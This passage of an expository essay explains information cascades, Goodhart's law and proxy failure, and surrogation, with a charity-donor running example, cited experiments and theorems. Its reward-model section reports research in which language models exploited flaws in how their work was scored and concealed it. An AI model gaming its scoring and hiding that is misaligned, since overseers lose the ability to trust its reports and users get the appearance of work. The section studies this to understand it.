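Now suppose both of them gave. If the charity is good, the probability of this was 5/9. There was a 4/9 chance that both had favourable evidence, and a 1/9 chance that only she did and his coin toss came out in favour of giving. If the charity is bad, the probability that both gave was 2/9. So after two gifts the charity is good with probability 5/7, or about 71%. A third donor whose own evidence is unfavourable will still put the probability at 56% and give. Since she would give whatever her evidence was, later donors can't learn anything about it from her gift. The fourth donor is therefore in the same position and also gives, as does everyone who comes later.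 This is an information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

If only one of the first two donors gave, which happens with probability 2/9, the third is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has started after ten donors is only about 1 in 1,800. Each pair is 2.5 times as likely to start a correct cascade as a wrong one, so the group eventually settles on the wrong choice with probability 2/7.

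This is hardly better than the 67% each donor could have managed alone. If 101 of them had written down their evidence and taken a majority vote, they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. But a donor who copies does slightly better for herself and leaves the people behind her no better informed.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper that two journals have already rejected. A referee at a third journal who knows this has reason to lean towards rejection, even if she rather likes the paper. If her journal also rejects it, the next referee will see three rejections, though the third may add little evidence to the first two.

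A tick at the stall could make donors' decisions worse. If the tick is right 68% of the time and each donor's own evidence is right 67% of the time, every donor, including the first, follows the tick even when her own evidence disagrees. The group is then right 68% of the time, instead of 71% without the tick. An extra signal can't hurt someone deciding alone, but an early version of *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) uses this kind of example to show that it can hurt a group, because people stop revealing what they know.

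Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on little evidence. If the local paper ran an unfavourable report about as reliable as one donor's evidence, the next donor with unfavourable evidence of her own would keep her money. This would be true even if a thousand people had already given, because all their gifts together would be no stronger evidence than the two that started the cascade.

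*Information Cascades and Social Learning* mentions the Talmud's account that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that the junior judges had to vote before they heard what their elders thought.

### Letting people choose more finely

The donors at the fair could only give or not give. In 1993 the economist In Ho Lee asked what happens when people can express their beliefs more finely. Suppose each donor can give any amount up to $200, and does best by giving in proportion to how likely she thinks the charity is to be good. If the first donor has favourable evidence, she gives $133. The second gives $160 if his evidence is also favourable, and $100 if it isn't. Anyone watching can work out both donors' evidence from the amounts they gave, so no evidence is lost, and by the hundredth donor the group knows nearly as much as if everyone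 had shared their evidence directly.

Lee found that a group can settle permanently on the wrong answer when people choose from a fixed list of options, but not when their choices vary finely enough with their beliefs. In their full survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) stress how much depends on choices continuing to respond to beliefs. If the stall accepted no more than $150 per donor, three donors in a row with favourable evidence would be enough to stop the learning. The fourth would give the full $150 whatever her evidence was, and the charity could still be bad.

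Adding a few more options may not help. Suppose the stall accepts only $0, $100 or $200, and each donor picks the amount closest to her ideal, which is $133 if her evidence is favourable and $67 if it is unfavourable. Every donor then gives $100, so nobody learns anything from anyone else's donation. Later donors therefore know less than if the only choices had been yes and no.

In Banerjee's model, cascades form even though people can choose any point on a line. Near misses are not rewarded, so people do better to copy someone's exact choice than to move slightly towards their own evidence. Huck and Oechssler (1997), in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, found a case in which near misses do count and cascades still form. That case has only two kinds of private evidence, and adding a third makes the cascades disappear.

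A group whose members say only yes or no can also escape lasting error if a few of them occasionally have nearly conclusive evidence. A donor who used to work in the charity's warehouse won't be swayed by how many people gave before her. If she walks past the stall, the people behind her can learn something from her choice. So coarse choices do lasting harm mainly where nobody ever knows much more than anyone else.

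### Whether people copy too much or too little

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose at random between two urns, one holding two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, the other holding one marked *a* and two marked *b*. Students took turns drawing a ball in private and guessing aloud which urn it came from, and earned money for a correct guess. Each draw indicated the right urn two times in three, as at the charity fair. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

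So people do copy others against their own evidence, but less often than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments and compared each choice with the one that would have paid best, given how the other participants behaved. When it paid to go against their own draw and follow the others, people stuck with their own draw more than half the time. On average, they abandoned their own evidence only once the odds against it were worse than two to one, when anything worse than even should have been enough.

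*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) found the same bias but estimated that it was smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the draws from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true figures. The 2012 paper used those figures and a slightly different collection of 30,683 choices. It found that when people should have followed others, they made the best choice 60% of the time, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. When they should have trusted their own draw, they did so 92% of the time. People gave up their own evidence at odds of about three to two, lower than Weizsäcker had estimated.

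Ziegelmeyer and colleagues call the participants moderately successful, because when they should have followed others they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned. That is less impressive than it sounds, because where the best choice is right two times in three, tossing a coin would already earn 75% of the maximum. The researchers also mention a later experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 choices, in which people hardly favoured their own evidence. So the bias probably exists in many experiments, but its size seems to depend a good deal on the set-up. The bias fits the advice studies described earlier, in which people stayed too close to their first estimates.

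A mistake for the individual may help the group. Suppose the second donor at the fair always follows his own evidence when it conflicts with the first donor's choice, instead of tossing a coin. He is no worse off, since he thought the two options equally good. But his choice now reveals his evidence, and the chance that the group ends up right rises from 71% to 80%. Mild stubbornness of the kind Weizsäcker found can have a similar effect, even when it leaves the stubborn person worse off.

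Long experiments also suggest that the simple model probably overstates how often groups get stuck for good. In *Self-correcting information cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran long sequences of choices in conditions where the theory predicts severe cascades. The cascades were short-lived, and when one reversed, it usually went from wrong to right. If people sometimes follow their own evidence when they would do better to copy others, their choices keep revealing that evidence, and a wrong consensus is less likely to last.

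We can't infer much from these results about how harmful a bare verdict is outside the laboratory. Everyone in the urn experiments wanted the same thing, knew how reliable the draws were, and could have stated their whole evidence in one letter. The donor and her friend may disagree about what makes a charity good, and his reasons may take an hour to explain.

A more useful experiment would offer people real charities whose results the researchers knew. Some donors would see only a tick, others the score, and others a few facts about whom the charity helped and at what cost. In each group, some would share the site's aims and some wouldn't. After the donors had chosen, the researchers would announce a change, such as a jump in the price of nets, and see who revised their choice and whether they were right to. If donors who saw only the tick did about as well as the rest, the worry about coarse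 signals would matter little in practice. They might even do better, if Dawes is right that people combine facts badly. To study copying, researchers could send donors past a stall one by one. Some would see only who had given before them, while others would hear how confident each earlier donor was, and why.

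## When pursuing a proxy makes things worse

At the charity fair, the tick was right 68% of the time no matter how many donors relied on it. A real tick might not stay that accurate, because directors who want the donors' money will try to improve whatever the site measures. Some will cut waste, as the donors wanted, and others will relabel office rent as programme spending. Whether the donors end up better off depends on what the directors give up to earn the tick and how far they go to get it.

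### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about British monetary policy that a pattern in the statistics tends to break down once officials try to use it to control something. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) mentions that Campbell arguably made the point first. The best-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

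Of the three, only Campbell mentions damage to the thing measured. A measure can become useless without leaving anyone worse off. If every charity learns how to earn the tick, the tick no longer helps the donor choose, but the villages may still get as many nets as before. John, Caldwell and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any case in which pressure makes a proxy a worse guide to its goal. Neth borrows the term for the narrower, more serious case in which pursuing the proxy lowers the value it stood for, which is the case that matters to the donor.

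### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the link between a goal and its proxy can break. Several often occur together, but some do much more harm than others.

Regressional failure is the mildest, and nobody can avoid it. Anyone who picks a charity for its high score is also picking it for a lucky error in the score. Let *V* be the good a charity does, *X* the site's error, and *S* = *V* + *X* the score. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normal with the same variance σ², and that *V* averages μ while *X* averages zero. The variance of *S* is then 2σ², and the covariance of *V* and *S* is σ². So the expected value of a charity with score *s* is

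μ + (σ² / 2σ²)(*s* − μ) = μ + ½(*s* − μ).

The charity should beat the average by half as much as its score does. This also follows without the formula, because *V* − μ and *X* have the same distribution, so each should account for half of the score's excess over the average.

Suppose the average value is 50 and the standard deviations of value and error are both 10. A charity scoring 80 then has an expected value of 65. If a donor picks the top scorer among 10 charities, its expected score is about 72 and its expected value about 61. Among 1,000 charities, the figures are about 96 and 73. Choosing from the longer list will disappoint her more, but she will also do more good. In general, the real share of the gain in score is the square of the correlation between value and score. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which compares Goodhart's law with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, calls the rest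 "pure gaming" and correctly notes that it grows without limit as selection gets harsher. In this model, however, the real gain also grows without limit, and the rest comes from error rather than gaming.

Extremal failure occurs when choosing by the proxy takes people outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose that among charities spending between 60% and 85% of their money on programmes, those that spend a larger share do more good. A charity that spends 99% may have nobody left to check whether the bed nets it bought arrived. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sharp. A donor could study a thousand ordinary charities and see no sign of the problem.

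Causal failure comes from acting on the proxy or on something connected with it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If she builds many in one place, they slow the wind down and the model no longer holds there, even if it was perfectly accurate before she used it.

In adversarial failure, other people cause the harm by pursuing their own aims. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the area ended up with more snakes than before. This kind of failure can also happen when nobody has offered a reward. A fraudster who knows that donors look for the tick can set up a charity that meets the site's formula and does nothing else, and donors searching for the tick will find him.

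John and colleagues find cases like these in fields whose researchers rarely read one another's work. The dead rats in their title are from colonial Hanoi, where officials paid for rat tails, so people began breeding rats. They also discuss the brain's dopamine signals, which addictive drugs can set off without providing anything of value, and the peacock's tail, which peahens use to choose a mate. Not every case ends as Hanoi's did. John and colleagues note that the failure is often only partial, and peahens presumably still do better by looking at tails than by choosing at random.

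### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a model in which pursuing a proxy can make things worse even when the measure is accurate and nobody is cheating. The paper is about a designer who can't write down everything she cares about and gives a robot a partial list, but Neth applies the model to anyone who maximises a proxy.

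A state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. True utility rises with every feature, but proxy utility rises only with the features it includes. A state is feasible only if a constraint function, which also rises with every feature, stays within a limit. The central theorem is that if pursuing the proxy settles on a feasible state where proxy utility is as high as possible, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest level.

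The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy were at its highest while some unmeasured feature was still above its minimum. Lowering that feature a little would leave the proxy unchanged and free resources. Spending those on a measured feature would raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its highest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises for a while, levels off, and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two of the four the proxy includes.

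The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that every bit of an unmeasured feature uses up resources that could have gone towards the proxy. This is often roughly true, but some unmeasured features also increase the proxy. If a charity stopped treating villagers with respect, they might stop helping to unload its trucks, and it would then deliver fewer nets. A director who cared only about the number of nets would therefore still treat the villagers with some respect, but only as much as the deliveries required, which may be a lot less than the villagers deserve.

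Driving the unmeasured features to their minimum might not even be a mistake, since those features may matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the cost function allows must be closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is undesirable or that the cost function rules out. Given this condition, they prove that fully pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, as long as some unmeasured feature can fall low enough.

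Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it ignores the lower bounds on features. Features often can't fall very low, and then Compactness may hold even though pursuing the proxy leaves people better off than they were. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, then every state that the available resources allow is no worse than that limit. Without the lower bounds, the set of these states is unbounded, which violates Compactness. But pursuing a proxy can surely do harm even if things can't get infinitely bad.

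### Neth's example and his two conditions

Neth works with two features, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. He suggests happiness and beauty. For the donor, *x* could be how many nets a charity delivers and *y* how carefully it shows families how to hang and mend them, each on some suitable scale. True value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the charity can afford anything that satisfies

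2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the last, so the charity does better with some of both. Its best option is to split its budget evenly, with 2^*x* = 2^*y* = 10. Then *x* and *y* are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If it maximises the proxy instead, *y* falls to zero, which still uses 1 of the budget of 20 because 2^0 = 1. That leaves 2^*x* = 19, so *x* and the total are both about 4.25.

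This is a serious loss for a charity that starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a small gain for one that starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

Neth makes no assumption about the route. But suppose the charity at (3, 3) first spends its spare money on raising *x*, and takes from *y* only when that money runs out. The last column of the table shows how much *y* it must then give up per unit of *x*, for a very small increase in *x*.

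| Nets delivered (*x*) | Care taken (*y*) | Total value | *y* given up per further unit of *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | none |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 11 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 |

Pursuing the proxy helps until the spare money runs out. By the time *x* reaches 4, the charity is back where it began, and nearly all the damage comes from the last quarter of a unit. A charity that starts at (2, 2) and follows the same rule also arrives at (4, 2). If it stops there, it has raised its total from 4 to 6, but if it continues for the last quarter of a unit, it keeps only 0.25 of that gain.

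Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness. Minimal Balance requires at least one unmeasured feature to be above its minimum in any feasible state with the highest true value. The theorem then implies that maximising the proxy never maximises true value. Minimal Balance holds in the example because *y* is 3.32 in the best state, which is above its minimum. But the theorem doesn't imply that maximising the proxy would leave the charity at (2, 2) worse off than it is now, and in fact it wouldn't.

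Actual Balance is a stricter condition. It requires that some unmeasured feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. It holds at (3, 3), since no state with *y* at zero is worth more than 4.25, and fails at (2, 2). Wherever it holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. The department may benefit from publishing more papers that are slightly less significant. But if its papers now have some significance, no number of papers with none would make up for the loss.

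Both conditions require less of people's values than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states as better or worse, without saying by how much. Both also allow for a limit to how bad things can get.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. The theorem shows that the unmeasured features end up at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that any state like that is worse than the present. Someone who thought the department should publish as much as possible would deny Actual Balance. Neth shows that they would then have to say that enough papers could make up for the complete loss of anything their count leaves out. Few people would want to say that about research or charity.

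Neth also measures the loss in two ways. Ideal proxy loss compares the result with the best possible state, and is 2.40 in the example. Actual proxy loss compares it with the starting point, and is 1.75 for the charity at (3, 3) and −0.25 for the one at (2, 2). The ideal loss is the most effort worth spending to pursue the true value directly. If finding out what really matters and aiming at that would take the charity more than 2.40 worth of effort, it would do better to maximise the proxy, even though doing so is bad.

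### Errors that are occasionally enormous

The donor who chose by a noisy score did better the more charities she chose from, because normally distributed errors are rarely very large. She does less well with other kinds of error. Suppose a site estimates how much good each of 10,000 charities does per dollar, on a scale with no upper limit. The true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The site's estimates are exactly right except for ten charities picked at random, where a spreadsheet error adds some random number of thousands to the score.

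| Group the donor picks from | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All the charities | 50 |
| Top half by score | 75 |
| Top 10% | 95 |
| Top 3% | 97 |
| Top 1% | 95 |
| Top 0.2% | 75 |
| Top 0.1% | 50 |

Choosing charities with higher scores helps the donor until she reaches the part of the list where scoring errors are common. The top ten charities are all there because of errors, so if she insists on the best scores, she gets no useful information from the site. This happens even though the site scores 99.9% of charities correctly.

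Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a normal curve. If the errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, the average value of the selected group falls back towards the average of an unselected group as the bar rises. This happens because when two quantities add up to a huge total and one has a heavy tail, usually only one of them is extreme, and here it is usually the error. If very large errors are rare enough and value has no ceiling, the average value keeps rising with the bar.

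El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further selection on a proxy is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. If value has a ceiling and the chance of an error falls off exponentially with its size, the average value of the selected group levels off as selection gets stricter. If the errors instead follow a power law, which has heavier tails, the average rises and then falls. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same distinction to the training of general-purpose AI.

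El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If score and value correlate at 0.9, which is very high for social science, it may be a mistake to select more strictly than roughly the top half. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These are rough figures for an unfavourable case. With normal errors, the selected group keeps improving as selection gets stricter. The result also depends on how the tail of the errors compares with the tail of the values. If a few charities do a hundred times as much good as the rest, an extremely high score is more likely to be accurate.

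If the errors in a score are independent of value, choosing charities that score above some bar can't be worse on average than choosing at random, because a better charity always has at least as good a chance of clearing the bar as a worse one. The only harm possible in this case is losing some or all of what a gentler use of the score would have gained. The choice can be worse than random only if the errors are larger where the value is lower. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of value, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. As the bar rises, the average value of the options that clear it falls without limit. Charities might be a little like this, since a fraudulent charity can invent results more freely than an honest one can exaggerate them.

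### Reward models

The clearest measurements come from machine learning, because researchers can optimize for a proxy progressively harder and track the results. To make a language model more helpful, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy for what people want.

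*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reported what happens when this training goes on for longer. The researchers used a separate "gold" reward model in place of people, so they could measure the true score at every stage. They measured the pressure by KL divergence, a statistic for how far the trained model's answers had moved from the original model's. The true score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Neth draws the same curve for proxy failure in general, though the "true" score in this experiment was itself only another model's output.

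Gao and his co-authors also describe a possible causal failure. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training against it would then produce longer answers that are no better. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because the models of 2022 weren't capable of it, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. That caution matters more now. Neth cites 2025 research in which language models exploited flaws in how researchers scored their work and hid it.

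*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the same curve depends on the number of comparisons people made to train the reward model. Both the curve's height and its turning point must depend on that number, so a developer can't assume that an amount of training that was safe in one project will be safe in another. Similarly, how much donors can rely on the score from the donor's site should depend partly on how much evidence the staff used to set it up.

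Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have the heavy tails that would make extreme selection useless. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 produced by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. This is mildly reassuring about the small, now old models they tested, but less so about the models' errors, because the researchers could see only the scores and thought the errors probably weren't independent of quality.

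### The case for using proxies anyway

A director could accept every theorem above and keep using her proxy. The results of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Neth show where full pursuit of a proxy ends up, but they don't show how long it takes to get there, and most people never come close. A university department that counts papers also has teaching to do, members who would be embarrassed by worthless papers, and a new head every few years who counts something else. Neth accepts that his results are about the long run and recalls Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. He replies that it would be foolish to rely on dying before the proxy fails. That reply is fair for a powerful AI system or a large government programme, but less so for a woman who counts her steps.

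Pursuing a proxy can also improve things for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy covers the features people currently value most, relative to the resources needed for a little more of each, then raising it also raises true value, at least near the starting point. This requires that nobody wastes resources, so that whatever the unmeasured features lose goes to the measured ones. In the example above, a charity with a lot of care and few nets would improve things by pursuing nets. It would start to make things worse only after increasing nets took more resources than increasing care.

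Whether a proxy makes things worse also depends on what people would use instead. Neth admits that nobody can write down the true utility function, let alone maximise it. A director who stopped counting nets might go by her general impression of how things were going. That impression is also a rough proxy for the good her charity does, and Meehl and Dawes give reason to distrust it. If her charity was at (2, 2), it would have gained from even the most stupid pursuit of the number of nets, and gained eight times as much by stopping in time.

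So the model supports criticizing how far people pursue proxies more than criticizing them for having proxies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same concession when discussing far higher stakes. These mechanisms don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that pursuing one harder always makes things worse.

### Telling when a proxy has gone too far

A weaker correlation between score and value is weak evidence that the score has stopped working. In the example with normal errors, the correlation is 0.71 across all charities but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because the scores in that group differ so little. Those charities still do far more good than average, and the donor has no better way to choose.

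Good results from before anyone pursued the proxy don't prove much either. Most of the formulas in Meehl's contests made predictions that nobody stood to gain by influencing. A formula might do well under those conditions but fail in its first year as an admissions rule, once applicants knew what was in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the same pressure that it will guide.

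For the charity site, this would mean paying to measure the good directly in a sample of places while charities were competing for the tick. Inspectors might visit villages and count the children sleeping under sound nets, then count again two years later. The site would then compare charities that had raised their scores a lot in the meantime with similar ones that hadn't. If the villages served by the first group improved more, pursuing the score was still worthwhile. If they did worse, charities had pushed the score past its useful range, even if high scorers were still better than low scorers on average.

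The pattern would also show what had gone wrong. If high scorers did worse than the inspectors expected but still better than everyone below them, the cause would probably be ordinary regression to the mean, and donors should carry on as before. If the very highest scorers did worse than those just beneath them, the problem would be at the extremes, and the site could stop rewarding increases above a certain score. If charities had raised their scores without any change in the villages, either the score never measured a cause of good work or directors had learnt to game it. The inspectors could look for gaming by checking whether the gains began when the site published its formula.

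Even a clear decline might have another cause. Neth points out that natural disasters or other people's actions can make things worse while pursuing the proxy does some good. Neth also notes that the harm from a proxy may take years to appear. A drought could ruin the villages' health in the same two years. The site could partly address this by introducing its ticks in some regions before others and comparing the results. It would also have to withhold the inspectors' results from donors for a while, since directors would otherwise start to work on those instead. The inspectors would need to notice things that weren't on their forms, such as a village where every child had a net but nobody had been taught to mend one.

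## Whether measures replace aims in people's minds

A charity director who relabels office rent to earn the tick may know that this does nothing for the villages. The tick has changed her behaviour but not her idea of a good charity, and she would stop relabelling if donors stopped looking at the tick. Another director might come to believe that a high share of programme spending is itself the good her charity does. The two directors are hard to tell apart because both relabel the rent. Most of the experiments relevant to this difference come from accounting and consumer psychology, and few last longer than a day.

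### Pay and surrogation

Accounting researchers call the second director's mistake surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the thing it was meant to measure. The word comes from *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012). A firm that aims to please its customers might track this with a survey, and its managers might then act as though pleasing customers just meant getting high survey scores. *Lost in Translation* explains surrogation by attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. People who face a hard question, such as whether the customers are pleased, often answer an easier one, such as what the survey found, without noticing the switch.

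They predicted that managers would do this more when their pay depended on a single measure of an aim than when it depended on several, and their two experiments supported the prediction. Attribute substitution would explain this, because if the survey, the number of complaints and the number of returning customers give conflicting results, managers have no single easy question to replace the hard one.

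Incentives alone could also explain why the two groups behaved differently, even if nobody in either confused the measure with the aim. Workers tend to shift effort towards whatever their employer rewards. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) cites evidence from Australian workplaces, mostly in manufacturing, that people helped each other less when promotion depended on individual performance. A manager with a bonus for survey scores has a good reason to neglect whatever the survey doesn't measure, even if she knows exactly what that is. If she has bonuses for three measures, her pay depends on more of what pleases customers, so working for the money looks more like pursuing the aim.

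A researcher can separate the two explanations by taking pay out of the decision. Suppose some directors earn a bonus for raising their charity's spending ratio, and others earn a flat salary. All of them then advise a different charity on which of two programmes to fund. One programme has the better ratio and the other saves more children, and the directors can see both figures. They receive the same fee whichever they recommend, so if the directors who earned the bonus still favour the programme with the better ratio more often than the others do, greed can't be the reason. They might have inferred from the bonus that their employer had good reason to care about the ratio, so the researcher should also tell all the directors what the ratio leaves out.

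Another approach is to vary something that doesn't affect the bonus for a given score. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), by Choi and his co-authors, found that managers surrogated less when they had helped choose the strategy that the measures stood for. Pay alone doesn't easily explain this, since a given survey score earns the same bonus whoever picked the strategy. But managers who help choose a strategy may also care about it more and give up some pay for it, without being any clearer about the difference between the strategy and its measure.

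To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it didn't reduce surrogation. This suggests that reminding people what a measure is for may not be enough. The researchers conclude that taking part in the choice is both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation, which seems too strong. Failing to find an effect of deliberation doesn't show that it has none, and their own earlier experiments found that basing pay on several measures also reduced surrogation.

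*Surrogation* (2018) examines the roles of measurement and cognitive effort. It describes measures as concrete stand-ins for abstract objectives, which makes them easy to substitute for those objectives. If surrogation is a mental shortcut, people should do it less when they think harder. The null result on deliberation is weak evidence against the shortcut explanation, since someone can think hard about a strategy and still take the shortcut later when making a decision.

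### Points and specifications

Points make a cleaner test than bonuses because they have no value beyond what they can be exchanged for. AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and his colleagues in which students could work for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or seven minutes to get a gallon of pistachio. Most students given this choice directly took the shorter job. Others chose between the same two jobs but earned points to exchange for the ice cream. The shorter job earned 60 points, which was enough for the vanilla, and the longer one earned the 100 needed for the pistachio. Many more of these students chose the longer job.

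The longer task earned 67% more points for 17% more work, but the points could only be exchanged for ice cream. A student who preferred vanilla and worked the extra minute got more points but a dessert she liked less. Pistachio required more points, which she might have taken as a sign that it was better, though most people already know which flavour they prefer.

Hsee and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, call this an illusion of advantage and describe two others. In an illusion of certainty, a risky option looks safe because the points are guaranteed, even though the prize isn't. In an illusion of linearity, people earn points at a steady rate and overlook that each further point brings a smaller reward. Someone who earns ten points an hour may keep working at the same pace long after more points would get her little that she wants. Spiller and Ariely (2020) similarly noted that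 people focus on a medium beyond what it will let them consume.

The students need not have valued points for their own sake. They may have compared the two totals because that was easy, and felt slightly foolish when they collected the pistachio. The experiment shows that a number can replace a person's judgement about a particular choice, even when she gains nothing by following it, but not that her standard of a good dessert has changed.

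Hsee and other colleagues later studied product specifications, such as a camera's megapixels, in *Specification Seeking* (2009). People could try the products themselves, so the specifications gave them little or no new information. The specifications still affected which product people preferred, even when the same people had called them uninformative. They affected choices more than how much people liked each product. Someone might therefore like one camera's pictures better but choose the other for its megapixel count. She still has her own evaluation, but it has lost some of its influence over what she does. Asking her only which camera she liked would not reveal this change.

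### Counting something one enjoys

The Fitbit wearers in Nguyen's holiday story presumably once walked because they liked it. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) tested how counting affects an activity people already enjoy. She paid students to take part but offered nothing extra for doing more.

In Etkin's first experiment, 105 students coloured simple shapes for ten minutes. Half of them clicked a mouse after each shape and saw a running total. In the second, some students could choose whether to wear a pedometer for a day and check their steps, and all but four did. The others wore one that she had taped shut, supposedly to test whether it was comfortable. The third experiment added a group who could choose whether to look at their steps. In the fourth, 310 students read for eight minutes, and some were shown how many pages they had finished.

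| Activity | Amount done, uncounted | Amount done, counted | Enjoyment out of 7, uncounted | Enjoyment out of 7, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 6.9 shapes | 8.7 shapes | 5.13 | 4.63 |
| Walking, chose to wear the pedometer | about 1,100 steps | about 2,900 steps | 5.33 | 4.82 |
| Walking, asked to check the count | about 1,450 steps | about 3,170 steps | 5.21 | 4.47 |
| Walking, free to check the count | about 1,450 steps | about 3,100 steps | 5.21 | 4.43 |
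| Reading | 13.4 pages | 16.1 pages | 5.97 | 5.19 |

The step figures are Etkin's averages, which she calculated on a logarithmic scale, converted back into steps. The page counts cover all the readers, but the enjoyment scores in that row cover only the readers she had told nothing about the purpose of reading.

People whose activity was counted consistently did more and enjoyed it less. The drop in enjoyment for colouring fell just short of statistical significance, but it appeared again in a follow-up with 160 students. In the follow-up, the uncounted group clicked to see a random letter instead of a total, so clicking and being interrupted can't explain the drop. In the first experiment, the students whose shapes were counted also used fewer colours, and raters scored their pictures lower for creativity, at 2.58 out of 5 against 3.02. The number of shapes rose while creativity, which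 the count left out, fell, much as in Neth's model of a charity that counts only its nets.

The effect on walking looks too large. In the second experiment, a student one standard deviation below the average for the uncounted group took fewer than 200 steps between morning and late afternoon, which is hardly possible for someone going to classes. Some of the sealed pedometers probably recorded badly or spent the day in a bag, although nearly everyone said they had worn theirs. The number of pages read is also uncertain evidence, since a student can get to page 16 faster by skimming. Neither problem affects the enjoyment ratings, because students gave those directly.

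Etkin thinks counting makes an activity feel like work. In the third experiment, students who could see their steps rated walking closer to "work" on a scale from "definitely work" to "definitely fun", and her statistical analysis linked this to their lower enjoyment. But that scale is almost another measure of enjoyment, so the link is weaker evidence than it seems. The reading experiment provides better evidence. Etkin told some students beforehand that reading was useful and educational. Without a page count, they rated their enjoyment at 5.18, lower than the other students did. Adding the count didn't lower their enjoyment further, and their rating was slightly higher, at 5.57, though this could easily be chance.

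Students who chose to wear a pedometer still enjoyed walking less than students whose steps weren't counted. So did those who could have ignored the display, 71% of whom looked at it. In the accounting experiments, however, choosing the strategy did help. These findings are compatible if choosing the aim matters more than agreeing to the measure, but no single experiment has compared the two kinds of choice.

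It isn't obvious that any of Etkin's students had made the count their aim. If they had, people who like difficult goals might have responded most strongly, but students' scores on a test of need for achievement made no difference to the effect on enjoyment. In her last two experiments, students who had seen a page count read less once it was gone, or were less likely to go on reading at all. This fits her view that counting had made reading less enjoyable, but it could also have happened because the count had become their reason for reading. A researcher could test these explanations by offering the students two more books, one with a page counter and one without, and seeing whether those who had been counting preferred the one with the counter.

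### The quarrel over rewards

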